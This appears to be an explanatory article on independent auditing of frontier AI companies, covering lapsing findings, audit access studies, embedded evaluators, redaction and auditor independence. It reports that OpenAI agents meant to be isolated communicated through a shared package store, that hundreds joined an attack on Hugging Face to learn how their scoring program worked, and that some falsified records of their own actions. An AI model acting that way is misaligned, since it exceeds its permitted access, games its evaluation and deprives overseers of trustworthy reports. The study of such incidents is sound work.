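### Findings that lapse

An audit report can remain on a company's website long after the company has changed. To make findings expire when their assumptions fail, Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different parts of the company at different intervals:

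- Safety culture, security and procedures change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a review of its own.
- Settings and the behaviour of the public service can change at any time, so software should monitor them continuously.

Suppose an auditor finds that a model cannot attack outside computers because it has no internet access. If the company later connects the model to the internet, that finding should lapse the same day, while the auditor's conclusions about the company's hiring checks remain valid.

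Someone has to notice that the system has changed, and a level 1 auditor, who usually leaves after a few weeks, must rely on the company to report it. At level 3, automatic monitoring would detect many changes, and a certificate would weaken as soon as a material change occurred. SB 315 requires an annual report, and neither DLA Piper nor LegiScan mentions findings that lapse before the next report.

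### What access, data and computing power achieve

Access to "all necessary materials" means different things in different audits. On the companies' voluntary promises, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how outsiders can make sure that access produces useful results.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks. They separately varied the auditors' access to a model's internal values, data (the number of questions or transcripts), and computing power (the size of the auditing network) to measure the effect of each.

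For the last two tasks in the table, accuracy is the chance that the network rates a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 1–3 percentage points | Error fell by 4–10 points with larger auditing networks |
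| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different case | 1,500 small classifiers | Accuracy rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 open-weight models | The first internal layer added 0.13 | Added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so more outputs help an auditor more than access to the model's internals. A larger auditing network also reduced the error on this task by 2 to 10 points. In the second task, an auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell a swapped "yes" from any other "yes" and can do no better than guess.

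Lie detection was more accurate with more transcripts and with access to the model's internal layers. Average accuracy was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to further layers barely improved accuracy.

These results suggest that one resource can sometimes substitute for another in an audit. In a bias audit, for example, a company that wants to keep its model's internals secret could offer many more queries instead. The extra queries would not help an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers.

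With full access and all the data, the lie detectors had an accuracy of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. More access sometimes made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues think the detectors may have learned features specific to the lies in their training data, such as traces of an instruction to deceive.

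The study covers only three tasks, two of them with small models and artificial data, and better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how much access a frontier audit needs, but they do show that the amount depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate its agents' behaviour. Two of the three investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process.

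1. *The terms.* OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and left out earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.
2. *The visits.* The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. The company invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days.
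3. *The data.* OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning.
4. *The analysis.* The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
5. *The review.* OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also suggested changes of structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them.
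6. *Publication.* The report came out on 26 August.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

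Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is another reason to keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

The visits added to the original two days improved the report. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. OpenAI also gave them a more complete set of transcripts for that visit, after they pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

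According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, so they could not test how it would behave in new situations. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers cannot check the missing material themselves, but they can see the investigators' judgement of whether it matters.

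The investigation explained one incident in detail. It did not assess, as an Illinois audit would, whether OpenAI's security was adequate or whether the company had followed its safety framework.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Krywko reports that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators at the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would see roughly what the company's internal risk staff see, and they could publish what they found.

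The main argument for *embedded evaluators* is that outsiders cannot verify a slowdown from public products. A company could delay its releases while improving its internal models at full speed. Someone inside could see training runs as they happen and question the people responsible. The investigation at OpenAI supports this argument, since later visits corrected findings from earlier ones.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argues that data alone is of little use, because an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Auditors mainly need access to people. Embedding evaluators in the company could provide that access, if the company lets them talk freely to its staff.

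Chiodo also objects that embedded evaluators would become part of the company. They would have a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Supporters could reply that rules can reduce this danger. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and independently selected audit teams at the highest level. Companies could also rotate evaluators. Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, to many outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. The two groups could check each other. If the outside auditors found a serious problem that the embedded team had not reported, people would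 have reason to question the embedded team's independence.

These safeguards would not solve every problem. A frontier model may still behave differently with an evaluator whom it recognises, wherever that person sits.

### Who decides what the public may read

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. Chiodo says a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this limit would work in practice, because she expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

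Later reporting gave some support to her concern. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

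The fear has some basis. Brundage and colleagues mention at least two frontier companies that have had AI research stolen, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The details of a new training method, for example, may be very valuable to a competitor and may also explain why a model deceives its users.

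A neutral third party could settle such disputes. At level 3 of the framework Brundage and colleagues propose, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could also inspect the audit itself. The public would still see a redacted version, but someone outside the company would know what had been removed. Illinois could have given its attorney general this role.

### Payment, future access and scarce experts

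Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for audits at the lower levels but would require the money to come from someone else at level 3. It could come from a common fund, which the trial with environmental auditors suggests would make reports more accurate. SB 315 and the White House accord both leave hiring the auditor to the developer.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent if the developer can withhold the next invitation, because that gives the developer influence over the current report. METR states that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they helpfully acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

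Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1, a set of independence rules published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He argues that the rules cannot prevent companies from using future access as leverage. He also finds that they do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could assess a company while discussing a well-paid job there.

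A legal right of access would weaken this leverage. A developer in Illinois will have to admit an auditor every year, whatever the last one wrote. But the developer can still choose a different auditor, so a stronger rule would have a public body assign auditors, or would fix their appointments for several years. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

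Stricter independence rules further reduce the already small number of people who qualify as auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Most of the people who understand frontier training best work for frontier developers or recently did.

Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but require more experts, who are already scarce. If six companies each needed ten specialists, they would need 60 people in total, or 30 if each specialist could serve two companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors for particular subjects, such as biology or computer security, so that each auditor would at least not have to employ every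 kind of expert.

### The risk of a checklist

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many doubts about the state of the science. A law that specified the tests now might therefore require bad ones. Companies would learn to pass them, auditors would have little reason to look further, and legislators might take years to add a test for a new danger. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

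In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. An auditor working through a checklist might have confirmed that the agents ran in separate environments and missed this route. An auditor free to follow up suspicious details would have had a better chance of finding it.

Having no standards is also risky. Reuters cites experts who fear that, without agreed standards and laws, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. An auditor may also find it hard to insist on more time or access if there is no rule on how much is normal.

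Regulators could standardise how audits are conducted but give auditors more freedom to choose tests suited to current models. They could set the minimum access auditors receive, require auditors to state the assurance level and assumptions behind each finding, and specify who reviews redactions. Brundage and colleagues favour a standard process of this kind that lets auditors change their methods and scope as problems emerge.

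Auditors' freedom to choose their own tests makes it harder to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. It would write standards subject to government approval, revise them as the technology changes, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.
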